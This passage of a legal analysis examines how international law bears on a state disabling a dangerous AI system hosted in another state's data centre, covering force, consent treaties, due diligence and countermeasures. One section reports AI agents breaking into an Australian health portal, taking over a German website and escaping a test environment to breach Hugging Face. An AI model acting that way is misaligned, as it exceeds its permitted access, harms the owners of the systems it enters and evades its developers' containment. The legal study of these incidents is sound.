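A can also argue that its operation is not force against B at all. B did not launch the attacks, a private company owns the servers and a private customer rented them, so any force is directed at the customer. American policy has some similar wording. In 2014 the United States told a UN expert group that the victim of a cyber armed attack does not need the host state's consent to respond there when the host will not, or cannot, end the attack. It added that if the host state is not also responsible for the attack, the victim must take reasonable measures to direct its defence only at the non-state actors.

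This is a weak argument about Article 2(4). The article protects a state's territory, and the building is on B's. Iran says expressly that the ban on force protects vital infrastructure whether its owner is public or private. The tests governments have adopted depend mainly on consequences, and a missile strike has the same consequences for B whoever the intended target was. The French and American lists of factors include intention, but only as one of several. The Court's 2005 judgment in *Congo v. Uganda* also counts against A. Uganda said its troops were in Congo to fight rebels who attacked it from there. The Court found that Uganda had violated the ban on force, since the rebel attacks were not attributable to Congo.

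A's argument would also lead to the strange result that B had no right to defend a private data centre on its territory against a foreign air force, because a strike on the building would not count as force against B.

The argument makes more sense as a claim of self-defence, in which A admits that it used force on B's territory but says that an armed attack by the AI system or its operators excuses it. France rejects this, holding that a state's failure or inability to stop private attackers creates no exception to the ban on force. Even under the American condition, A would have trouble defending the shutdown or the missile, because both would cut off service to 4,000 other customers and so would not be directed exclusively at the attacker. The deletion would meet the condition, but it is very unlikely to be force, so A would not need self-defence to justify it.

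## Can the host state consent in advance?

If B agrees to the deletion, it no longer matters whether a remote intrusion breaches sovereignty or which governments would count an outage as force. But A needs an answer within hours, and B's government has not given one. States that foresee this problem can agree on permission in advance, as the United States has done with several countries for searches of merchant ships.

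### What counts as consent

Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, valid consent excuses an act only towards the state that gave it, and only within the limits that state set. If A's operators reached B through hijacked routers in a third country, that country could still complain. B can consent before or during the deletion. If B approves only afterwards, it loses its right to complain, but A will have acted without knowing whether B would approve.

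Which officials can consent for B depends on what A is asking to do. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit a state to a treaty without showing special authorization. Other officials may have authority over particular matters. The International Law Commission's commentary contrasts permission to search an embassy with permission to set up a military base. A police cyber unit in B could probably agree to a joint inspection of a server, but probably not to the destruction of a building. If the official had no authority, it matters whether A knew or should have known.

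Consent must also be free. Fraud, corruption and coercion can all invalidate it, and Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat of force. So A cannot threaten to bomb the building at noon and then rely on B's permission to delete the copies. Finally, B must express its consent. Under the Commission's commentary, A cannot presume consent on the ground that B would have agreed if asked. B's six hours of silence are therefore not consent under the general law, even if A's request was reasonable.

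In *Congo v. Uganda*, Congo had let Ugandan troops act against rebels near the border between the two countries. The International Court of Justice held that this consent was not open-ended, that Congo could withdraw it without any particular formality, and that it had done so by 8 August 1998 at the latest. By the same reasoning, if B agreed to the deletion, A could not also copy the customer's files, and A would have to stop if B changed its mind halfway. Consent in a treaty is more dependable, because the treaty usually sets a notice period for leaving.

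The company that runs the data centre cannot consent on B's behalf. It can give A its passwords, which may settle any claim the company would have, but the sovereignty that A might breach belongs to B. Some police cooperation treaties let investigators read data with a private person's consent, but only because the states concerned agreed to that.

The company can more usefully suspend the customer's account itself. If it does so voluntarily at A's request, it is exercising its rights under its contract, and no state has acted on B's territory. A should ask rather than instruct, because a suspension on A's instructions would count as A's own act. Even then, it is hard to see which of B's rights the company would infringe by cutting off its own customer.

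States already consent to some foreign cyber operations on their networks. General Rudd, who heads US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that its teams had deployed more than a hundred times in recent years, to over 30 countries, to look for intruders on host networks. One team spent three months searching Lithuanian defence and foreign ministry systems "at the invitation of the Lithuanian government", according to the command. Lithuania expressly permitted a search of its government's own systems, which is a much smaller request than permission to erase a private customer's software.

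### When silence counts as permission

Ship-boarding treaties are the closest model for advance permission. If a warship suspects a merchant ship in international waters of carrying weapons material, it generally needs permission to board from the state whose flag the ship flies, according to the Arms Control Association. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, led to bilateral treaties that speed up these requests. The treaties follow earlier arrangements against drug smuggling, according to the U.S. State Department's *Ship Boarding Agreements*.

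The department has published the texts, including the *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Mongolia* (2007) and the corresponding agreements with the Marshall Islands (2004), Belize (2005), Croatia (2005) and the Bahamas (2008). The Bahamian agreement had not entered into force by 2011.

Under the Mongolian agreement, an American crew with reasonable grounds for suspicion asks a named authority, the chairman of Mongolia's General Intelligence Agency, to confirm that the ship is Mongolian and to permit a search. The request must include the basis for the suspicion and the ship's position. Mongolia must acknowledge the request immediately, and can then search the ship itself, let the Americans do it, join them or refuse. Mongolia has the same rights over American ships. The treaties differ on what happens if nobody answers.

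| Agreement with | Time to answer | The clock starts when | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 2 hours | The requested state receives the request | The requesting state may board, inspect documents, question people and search |
| Marshall Islands | 4 hours | The requested state acknowledges receipt | The same |
| Belize | 2 hours | The requested state acknowledges receipt | The requesting state must ask why. If it can reach nobody, it may board to check the ship's nationality, and may search once satisfied that the ship belongs to the silent state |
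| Croatia | 4 hours | The requested state receives a written request | None: boarding needs express written authorisation |
| Bahamas | 2 hours, to confirm or deny nationality | The requesting state first asks | The treaty has no clause on silence |

The agreements with Liberia and Panama also count two hours without an answer as consent, according to the Arms Control Association.

Such clauses are compatible with the rule against presumed consent because the state has expressed its consent in the treaty, and its later silence only triggers that consent. But silence gives the requesting state only a narrow permission to look for evidence. If American searchers find weapons material on a Mongolian ship, they may hold the ship, cargo and crew while they wait for instructions, and Mongolian law governs what happens to the cargo. The searchers may use only the minimum force necessary.

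The clauses that treat silence as consent also apply only at sea, outside any state's territorial waters. For action on land or in port, the Marshall Islands agreement only lets a party ask for technical help and leaves it free to authorise the other party to suppress proliferation in its territory. So the treaties are good evidence that states can agree to treat silence as consent, but weak evidence that they would do so for a building in their own capital.

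### A clause for servers

A server clause would have to adapt these terms to machines on land. The terms below are a sketch, and their numbers are negotiable.

- Contact point: each state names an office that can answer at any hour, as the ship-boarding treaties require, and that has the legal power to make a data centre disconnect a customer.
- Evidence: the request identifies the building and the machines, and includes the logs that link them to the attacks. Croatia's standard for ships, "sufficiently reliable information", would do as a starting point.
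- Permitted measures: silence allows the requesting state to enter the identified machines, check that the AI system is there and suspend it, keeping a copy for the host state. Erasing it requires express consent. The clause excludes force and any measure that cuts off other customers.
- Time limit: the host state has two hours from receipt, and the requesting state must try a second contact before it acts. The permission lapses after a day, or as soon as the host state objects.
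- Compensation: the requesting state pays if its suspicion proves unfounded or if it does more than was reasonably needed. The Bahamian agreement promises "effective recourse" in both situations.

Suspension is equivalent to holding the ship. It stops the attacks and preserves evidence about who rented the chips, and B can reverse it if A was wrong. The evidence requirement would probably be the hardest to negotiate. A may not want to reveal how its intelligence service found the machines, and a leak from B's office could warn whoever controls the system.

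Suppose that A and B had signed such a treaty, and that A sent its request six hours ago. Under Mongolia's terms, A could have entered the machines after two hours, provided that B had received the request, which A does not know. Under the Marshall Islands' terms, A would still have no permission, because B has acknowledged nothing. If the request did arrive, B broke its duty to acknowledge it immediately, but that breach would give A grounds for complaint, not permission to enter. Under Belize's terms, too, A would have no permission without an acknowledgement. Under Croatia's terms, B would be two hours late in answering, and A would still have to wait.

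The clause above would let A suspend the copies four hours before the invented case ends, but only if the request went to the agreed contact point. A contact point that both governments test regularly may therefore matter more than a short deadline. A would still need B's approval to erase the copies, and the clause would not cover the shutdown or the missile.

B could not escape the clause by cancelling it during the attack. The Mongolian agreement ends six months after notice and the Belizean one after a year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months' notice for a treaty that limits AI training, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Finke also mentions proposals for states to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, which they could halt by withholding the keys. A state with such a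 key could halt the infrastructure without breaking into it, though Finke's analysis assumes that states have no such system.

### The MIRI draft and its "Protective Actions"

In November 2025, Scher and co-authors from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty with a much broader form of advance consent. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI) by limiting AI training, restricting some research and gathering advanced chips in monitored facilities. Article XII, "Protective Actions", would let a party act when there is "credible evidence" that any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is developing or deploying ASI in breach of the draft's limits, or "imminently intends" to. The permitted measures include "cyber operations to sabotage AI development" and "military actions to disable or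 destroy AI hardware".

Under Article XII, the action must be "necessary and proportionate" and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the acting state must first take steps such as imposing sanctions or appealing to the Security Council. It must minimise harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". When it begins, or "as soon as security permits", it must publish a statement identifying its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It does not have to ask the host state's permission or warn it.

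The Executive Council reviews each Protective Action for compliance with Article XII after a state has taken it. If the Council finds the action "not necessary, proportionate, or properly targeted", it may order extra monitoring of the state that acted, make that state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it. Article XII sets no deadline for the review and gives the host state no right to compensation. A separate complaints procedure requires an acknowledgement within 36 hours and a clarification within five days. The drafters hope this is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they act.

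Even if A and B had both joined, the draft would probably not help A, because an attack on hospitals is not in itself an attempt to develop or deploy ASI. A would have to show that the copies, or the activity behind them, broke one of the draft's limits.

States could accept Article XII among themselves, because each would be consenting to action on its own territory in return for the same right over the others. The parties also promise not to treat "measured Protective Actions" as provocative. Consenting in this way to a cyber operation short of force is legally ordinary. Consent to force is harder to justify, because states cannot contract out of a peremptory norm, and many lawyers think the ban on force is one. The usual answer is that force does not breach the ban if the territorial state consents to it.

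Some treaties offer precedents for consenting to force in advance. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, but only if its Assembly decides to. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece or Turkey might act alone to restore its constitutional order. Turkey relied on that treaty when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether it could authorise force at all. Article XII is closer to the Cyprus model, because any party may act on its own judgement. A government secretly building the forbidden system will surely object to an attack, so the acting state would be relying on consent that the host state was trying to withdraw.

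The article has no legal effect against a non-party. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention provides that a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent, and under Article 35 the third state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. If B has not joined, the number of states that have signed does not change its rights. The parties also cannot release each other from their obligations to B under the UN Charter, because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties. The draft invokes self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter for "pre-emptive actions", but a treaty cannot widen that right against a non-party. The drafters remark that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" that it thinks necessary, which may be right as a prediction but is not a legal ground for such actions.

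None of the international AI arrangements that governments announced in 2026 appears to contain consent to cross-border action. On 25 September the United States announced a bilateral dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). An agreement to exchange messages does not imply permission to enter the other side's data centres. The channel could still make a request like A's harder to miss if each government has someone on duty to receive messages.

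## Must a state stop a dangerous AI system on its territory?

B has not agreed to the deletion, but A's legal position would improve if B itself had broken the law. The attacks on the hospitals might count as B's own act. Even if they do not, B might have breached a duty to stop them.

### Whose act is an AI attack?

States are responsible for the conduct of people and institutions, and the Articles on State Responsibility contain no rule about machines. A lawyer therefore looks for the people behind the AI system and asks how they are linked to B.

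If B's army ran the system, the attacks would be B's conduct under Article 4, even if they resulted from a fault. An accidental attack can breach the ban on force only if the ban does not require intention, which is disputed. Those who think that intention is not required rely on state practice and apply two tests of causation. B's conduct must have been necessary for the harm to occur, and B must reasonably have expected a use of force when it launched the system. An army that gave an untested system access to foreign networks would probably meet both tests. If a carefully tested system failed in a way that nobody could foresee, its launch would meet only the first test.

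State practice can be read in more than one way. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and blamed a technical malfunction, Pakistan still protested. But it complained of a violation of its airspace, which is a claim about sovereignty and does not require the missile to count as force. The objective view does have a practical advantage for a victim, because a system's logs may show what the system did but will seldom show what B's officers intended.

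Most dangerous AI systems belong to companies. Under Article 5, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the law has given the company governmental powers and it was using them at the time. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of private security firms that guard prisons. A firm that ran B's border checks with an AI system might fall under this article, but a company that rents out chips exercises no governmental power.

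Article 8 covers people acting under a state's direction or control as well as those acting on its instructions, but the test for control is strict. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the contra rebels' abuses to the United States, which had supported the rebels but had not had "effective control" of the operations concerned. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the Court declined to adopt it for attribution. So B does not control what an AI company's systems do merely because it licenses the company, subsidises it or buys its products.

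Article 8 also refers to the conduct of a "person or group of persons". If the customer in the hospital case ordered the attacks, A would have to show that B directed the customer. If the system had escaped everyone's control, there would be no person for B to have directed. If B controlled the software itself, as a pilot controls a drone, B's officials would be operating it and Article 4 would already apply.

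Finally, under Article 11 a state can make private conduct its own by acknowledging and adopting it. In November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States returned the former Shah. The Court held in 1980 that this approval made the continuing occupation an act of Iran. By analogy, B would not adopt the hospital attacks just by refusing to remove the copies, but it might if its president announced that the attacks would continue until A lifted its sanctions.

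The Court also found Iran responsible for doing nothing to protect the embassy in the days before the decree, when the militants were not yet its agents. A would need to argue that B had similarly failed to act.

### The Corfu Channel case

The general authority for such an argument is the Corfu Channel case. In May 1946, an Albanian shore battery fired at two British cruisers in the strait between Corfu and the mainland. Britain insisted on its right of passage and sent four warships through on 22 October. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel over Albania's objection and cut loose 22 mines.

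Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It accused Albania without evidence, and alternatively claimed that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's help, which the Court did not consider proved. The Court also refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters. But it let Britain rely on indirect evidence that left no room for reasonable doubt, because a victim cannot investigate freely on another state's territory. Albania had watched the strait closely for months, and experts who visited the coast concluded that lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court found that Albania must have known about them, and by eleven votes to five held it responsible for the explosions.

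The Court relied on several general principles, among them each state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights. Albania only had to notify shipping of the minefield and warn the approaching warships. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, it had enough time to warn the ships, because lookouts reported them almost two hours before the first explosion. The Court later ordered Albania to pay about £844,000.

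The same judgment found that Britain's minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty. The Court rejected Britain's arguments that it had acted in self-protection and needed to secure evidence, and described the right of intervention that Britain claimed as "the manifestation of a policy of force". It treated Albania's failure to do its duty and its slow diplomatic replies only as extenuating circumstances for Britain. It awarded Albania no money because it thought declaring the violation was sufficient satisfaction.

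A could therefore be right that B failed in its duty and still break the law by entering B's machines. Britain had not argued that its action was a countermeasure in the modern sense, so the judgment does not settle whether B's breach would justify A's operation as a countermeasure.

### What a host state has to do

Rules 6 and 7 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* apply the Corfu Channel principle to computers and call it due diligence. Under Rule 6, a state must take care not to let its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations.

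For private attackers, the Tallinn experts considered whether the operation would be unlawful if the host state had conducted it, which brings back the dispute over sovereignty. On the British view, B has no duty to stop a private intrusion that would be neither intervention nor force if B carried it out, because the intrusion affects no right of A's. Attacks that disable hospitals would probably still meet the unlawfulness condition, since Britain regards coercive disruption of essential medical services as prohibited intervention. The harm is also serious enough. The experts excluded inconvenience and minor disruption, but they did not require physical damage and gave interference with critical infrastructure as an example of sufficient harm.

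The duty also depends on the state knowing about the operation. The experts included cases where the state should have known in the normal course of events, since otherwise a government could avoid the duty by not looking. A detailed and credible request from A would give B actual knowledge once the right officials received it.

What is feasible depends on B's resources, and B may choose its own means. The obvious measure is to order the data centre to suspend the customer's account, which a technician could probably do in minutes. B's officials would first want to check A's evidence, because the customer may have done nothing wrong. If B's law gave no official the power to issue such an order, B could say that it was unable to act, but this defence is weak because a state's own law does not excuse a breach of international law.

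The experts rejected a general duty to prevent attacks, for example by monitoring networks or making them more secure. They agreed that the duty to stop an operation can apply before it begins, but only once somebody has taken material steps towards it. So B would have no duty to act while the copies were merely running on the rented chips. Once they began probing the hospitals' networks, B would have to act if it knew or should have known about the probing.

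An AI system may leave very little time between the first sign of an attack and the damage, which is a good argument for a wider duty. In Bosnia's genocide case, the International Court of Justice recognised such a duty to prevent genocide, which arises when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. But that duty comes from the Genocide Convention, and no treaty imposes a comparable one for AI.

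### Do states accept the duty?

France, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Finland, Norway, Italy, Switzerland, Japan and Costa Rica treat due diligence as binding in cyberspace, as does the African Union in its common position. Britain, New Zealand and Israel have doubts. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced that a cyber-specific obligation existed, and Israel said that year that it had not seen widespread practice beyond voluntary cooperation. The United States has not endorsed a binding rule.

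The doubters can point to voluntary norms that a UN group of governmental experts agreed in 2015. One is that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by means of information technology. Britain argued in 2021 that states would hardly have called this a non-binding norm if customary law already required it. Another of these voluntary norms, which is closer to A's situation, calls on states to respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. A later UN group added in 2021 that states are not expected to monitor all activity on their territory.

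Supporters can answer that the Corfu Channel judgment was about territory in general and needs no separate confirmation for each technology. This seems the better argument, and it is partly compatible with the doubts of New Zealand and Britain, which questioned a specific rule for cyberspace, not the 1949 judgment. The duty's content is much less certain than its existence. Australia's 2017 position, for example, is that a state which knows of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory, and can end it, "should" take reasonable steps. Read literally, neither this text nor the UN norm clearly covers a private customer or a runaway AI system, because only states commit internationally wrongful acts.

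### The climate opinion

The International Court of Justice explained in more detail what due diligence requires in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. Customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the Court held that the standard of diligence for the climate is "stringent". What a state must do depends on the available science, international rules and standards, and the state's capabilities. It may have to take precautionary measures, assess risks in advance, and notify and consult other states.

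The Court also said that private companies' emissions are not automatically the state's conduct, but that the state may be responsible if it fails to adopt the laws and regulations needed to limit them. This goes well beyond the Tallinn rules, because a state could be in breach before it knew of any particular harmful act.

The Court's advisory opinion is more safely read as a guide to what reasonable AI regulation might include than as the source of a duty to prevent AI attacks. A state that lets a company develop highly capable autonomous systems without any safety rules arguably resembles one that leaves a dangerous chemical plant unregulated. But the Court was interpreting an environmental rule with decades of treaties and scientific assessments behind it, and states have no agreed measure of significant harm from AI and no agreed standard of safe development. The opinion is also not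 binding, although courts and governments give the Court's advisory opinions great weight.

### The Medicare portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from documents that the government tabled in parliament, records that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI later explained that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI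 found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the intrusion, by emailing a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not look at the email for nearly 36 hours. It confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September, and he announced the breach on 24 September. He said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI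 agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Albanese called the incident unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it raised questions about whether the law had been broken, but called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* cites an ABC report that government sources thought a breach of Australian law unlikely.

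These statements concern the company's liability under Australian law. Australia does not appear to have accused the United States of breaching international law. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review required officials to consider whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient, and what AI companies should have to report. It does not mention the responsibility of any foreign state.

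On 10 November the Australian government accepted the review's 18 recommendations, but it did not publish the full report. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese described this more firmly, as mandatory reporting, in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. The government also plans legislation in 2027 and a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

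Recommendation 8 proposes that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop an AI model which does harm, if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The offence would work much like due diligence between states, since the company would answer for its own failure and nobody would have to prove that it wanted the model to act as it did. It might narrow the gaps in liability that Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers essential, especially for developers. When journalists asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no existing law, Albanese gave no direct answer, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

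Other countries had similar incidents. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a message board for AI agents (ETV Bharat, *Rogue OpenAI Agents Turn German Website Into Message Board For Other Bots*, 2026). OpenAI reported the case to the European Commission, which opened an inquiry (LB.ua, *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент*, 2026). In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

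### What the developer's state and the host state owed

OpenAI is an American company, so the United States was the developer's state. If the agent ran on American servers, the United States was also the host state. If the servers were elsewhere, the state hosting them would have had the same duty as B in the hospital case.

Under the Tallinn rules, neither state seems to have breached an obligation. The intrusion ended long before OpenAI noticed it, so no government had an operation to stop, and the harm was probably too slight to count as serious. But the vulnerability stayed open until 15 September, and a warning would have taken almost no effort. If American officials had learned of the vulnerability in August, there would have been a reasonable argument, based on the Corfu Channel judgment, that they had a duty to warn Australia, though the limited harm would still have been an obstacle.

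But a company's knowledge does not count as its government's knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone about such incidents. A state that required companies to report them would learn of them sooner but find it harder to deny that it knew, which gives governments a reason not to require reports. The idea that a state is sometimes responsible for what it should have known reduces this problem but does not remove it. It would hardly help Australia in this case, because OpenAI found the intrusion only by searching through billions of runs.

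A duty to prevent, modelled on the climate opinion, would fall more heavily on the developer's state than on the host state. The developer's state can require the company to test and contain its agents, whereas the host state may know only that a customer has rented some chips. Timing also matters, because the American government had much less reason to expect such behaviour when the Medicare intrusion happened, before the Hugging Face breach. It could not easily claim to be surprised by another such incident now.

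A state's duty of due diligence applies to the use of its territory. If a company operates its agent from its home country, an attack by that agent uses the home country's territory, even when the chips are abroad. If a developer has only published a model and a stranger runs it in another country, an attack does not use the territory of the developer's home country. In the hospital case, suppose that a laboratory in a third state had released the AI system and that the customer had rented chips in B to run it. The third state would have no attack on its territory to stop, and A could complain only that the third state had failed to regulate the release. Current law gives little support for that complaint.

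A's case against B is stronger, but it depends on where A sent the request and what it contained. Services Australia took five days to confirm a flaw in its own system, so six hours without a reply about a private customer's machines does not prove much. If A wrote to a public mailbox, B may not have known of the attacks at all. If A reached an office that B had designated for emergencies and sent logs identifying the machines, B should have known, and it should at least have replied and begun to check. For states that accept a binding duty, doing nothing after that would probably be a breach, and A could then consider countermeasures. A government that shares the British doubts would see only a failure to follow a voluntary norm.

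## Can countermeasures justify the action?

If B failed in its duty to stop the attacks on the hospitals, A might take a countermeasure by suspending its own duty to respect B's sovereignty. On the British view, the deletion needs no such justification because it is only an unfriendly but lawful act, which lawyers call retorsion.

The conditions for countermeasures are in Articles 49 to 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility, and Rules 20 to 25 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* adapt them to cyber operations. Courts developed these conditions in disputes about airline routes and a dam. According to Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2025), no state has publicly defended a cyber operation as a countermeasure, though he accepts that some cyber countermeasures may have taken place in secret. A also cannot assume that B shares its view of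 the law. China, Iran, Kenya and Pakistan do not mention countermeasures in their national positions, and Brazil has questioned whether the International Law Commission went beyond existing custom.

### The host state must have broken the law

In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the International Court of Justice held in 1997 that a countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrong, be directed against the state that committed it, and be proportionate to the injury. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its share of the work, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river onto its own territory to run the project alone. The court found that Hungary had committed a wrong, but that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure because it was out of proportion to the injury.

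An honest belief that B has broken the law does not protect A. According to the International Law Commission, a state that acts on its own assessment may itself be responsible if that assessment is wrong. A therefore has to be right about facts that are hard to see from outside, such as who in B read its request and what they did next. The answers in the table are inferences from applying the general law to five possibilities.

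| What happened in B | Has B wronged A? | Are countermeasures open to A? |
|---|---|---|
| B's army ran the AI system | Yes, if sovereignty is a rule | Yes |
| Officials had good evidence, could have suspended the customer's account and did nothing | Yes, if due diligence is binding | Yes, on that view |
| Officials were still checking the evidence after six hours | Probably not yet | No |
| The request lay unread in a public mailbox | Probably not | No |
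| B had no means of stopping the attacks | Probably not | No, though some writers disagree |

Even if B's army ran the system, A has to name the rule that B broke. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* considers a fictional military unit whose ransomware forces public hospitals to postpone operations and disrupts trains and courts. It finds a breach of sovereignty, because systems stopped working and the courts perform a governmental function. It finds neither a use of force nor prohibited intervention, since nothing shows that the attackers wanted to compel a decision. A government that does not accept sovereignty as a rule in itself would have to show that B broke a different rule. Britain, for example, would rely on the rule against intervention.

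If a private customer ran the system, the case for countermeasures depends on whether B breached a duty of due diligence. In 2021 the United States said that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation, but also that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". If that "must" is only political, B's inaction is not a breach and cannot justify countermeasures. A government that holds this view can hardly accuse B of breaking a legal duty it does not itself accept.

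Doubt over whether due diligence is binding matters less than it might seem, because states also disagree about sovereignty. In France's view, merely entering B's machines breaches sovereignty and needs an excuse, but France also regards due diligence as binding, so it may have one. Britain doubts that due diligence is binding but does not think the deletion needs an excuse. A government that takes a strict view of sovereignty and doubts due diligence is in the hardest position.

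*Police Your Own* (Strasberg and Gherezghiher, 2025), by two lawyers at the US Marine Corps' cyberspace command writing in a personal capacity, would allow countermeasures when the host state is unable to act. It proposes that if the host is unwilling, the countermeasure should put pressure on the host, and if the host is unable, the measure should go directly against the private attacker. The paper assumes that an unable host has breached its duty. But the duty, as the Tallinn experts describe it, covers only feasible measures, so a government that has done everything it can has not breached it. A could not then justify its action as a countermeasure, even though B might be glad of outside help. A would need B's consent, or an excuse that does not depend on wrongdoing by B.

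### Is deletion a way to make the host comply?

Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures "only" to induce the wrongdoer to meet its obligations to stop the wrong and repair the harm, not to punish it. A may suspend a different kind of obligation from the one B broke. For example, A could freeze B's assets or stop applying a trade agreement until B ordered the data centre to cut off the customer. These conventional countermeasures might take weeks to work, and the hospitals would be under attack in the meantime.

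Deletion stops the attacks whether or not B does anything, so B could object that A was not inducing it to do its duty but simply carrying out police work on B's territory. Governments seem to be less strict about this than the text of Article 49 suggests. In 2019 the Dutch government gave, as an example of a countermeasure, an operation to shut down networks or systems that another state is using for a cyberattack. Such an operation fits Article 49 easily, since a state that has lost its tools has to stop using them. The example fits the hospital case less well, because B's wrong is a failure to act, and B has still not acted after A erases the copies.

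A's case would be stronger if it suspended the copies and told B how to take control of them. B would then still have to act, and A could end its measure once B had control. Even so, a strict reader of Article 49 might say that A had removed the pressure on B by solving the problem for it.

### May the measure fall on a private company's servers?

Article 49 allows countermeasures only "against a State". On the better reading, this does not protect the machines just because they belong to a company. By entering the data centre, A breaks an obligation that it owes to B, so in law the measure is directed against B, even though the effects fall on a company.

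The Tallinn experts took a similar approach to a private firm that attacks another country. In a passage that Strasberg and Gherezghiher quote, they considered countermeasures against the firm inappropriate unless its conduct was attributable to its state, or the state knew of the conduct and wrongfully failed to control it. The servers may therefore be a target only if B is at fault. Strasberg and Gherezghiher call countermeasures aimed directly at private attackers controversial.

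Older practice gives some support for countermeasures that burden a company. In 1978 France stopped Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its flights from the American west coast to Paris. The United States responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal accepted that an airline could bear the burden of a dispute between governments, and did not find the American measure clearly disproportionate. But the United States was refusing access to its own airports, while A would be breaking into a building in B, which is a much more direct way to reach a company.

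The International Law Commission also accepts that companies may lose business, or even go bankrupt, when a state suspends a trade agreement as a countermeasure. It treats such losses as indirect effects that no state can entirely avoid. That reasoning applies to a customer whose service slows down while A works on neighbouring machines, but less clearly to the data centre and the customer who rented the chips, because A is interfering with them on purpose.

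Like consent, a countermeasure excuses A only towards B. Rule 25 of the Tallinn Manual prohibits countermeasures that violate an obligation owed to anyone else. If the building holds another country's embassy archives and A reads or destroys them, that country can complain regardless of B's wrongdoing.

### How much warning must the host get?

Before A acts, Article 52 requires it to call on B to comply, notify B of its decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. An injured state that needs urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights may skip the notice and the offer, but it must still make the call to comply.

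A has asked B to step in, but it is doubtful that this request counts as a call to comply. B's duty to act arises only when it knows about the attacks, so the request may have created the duty, and B had probably not yet done anything wrong when A sent it. A careful adviser would therefore have A send a second message after a reasonable time, stating that B is now in breach and must comply. The message takes little effort to send, and the wait before A acts may be short, because the International Law Commission set no minimum and accepts that the call to comply and the notice of countermeasures may even go out together.

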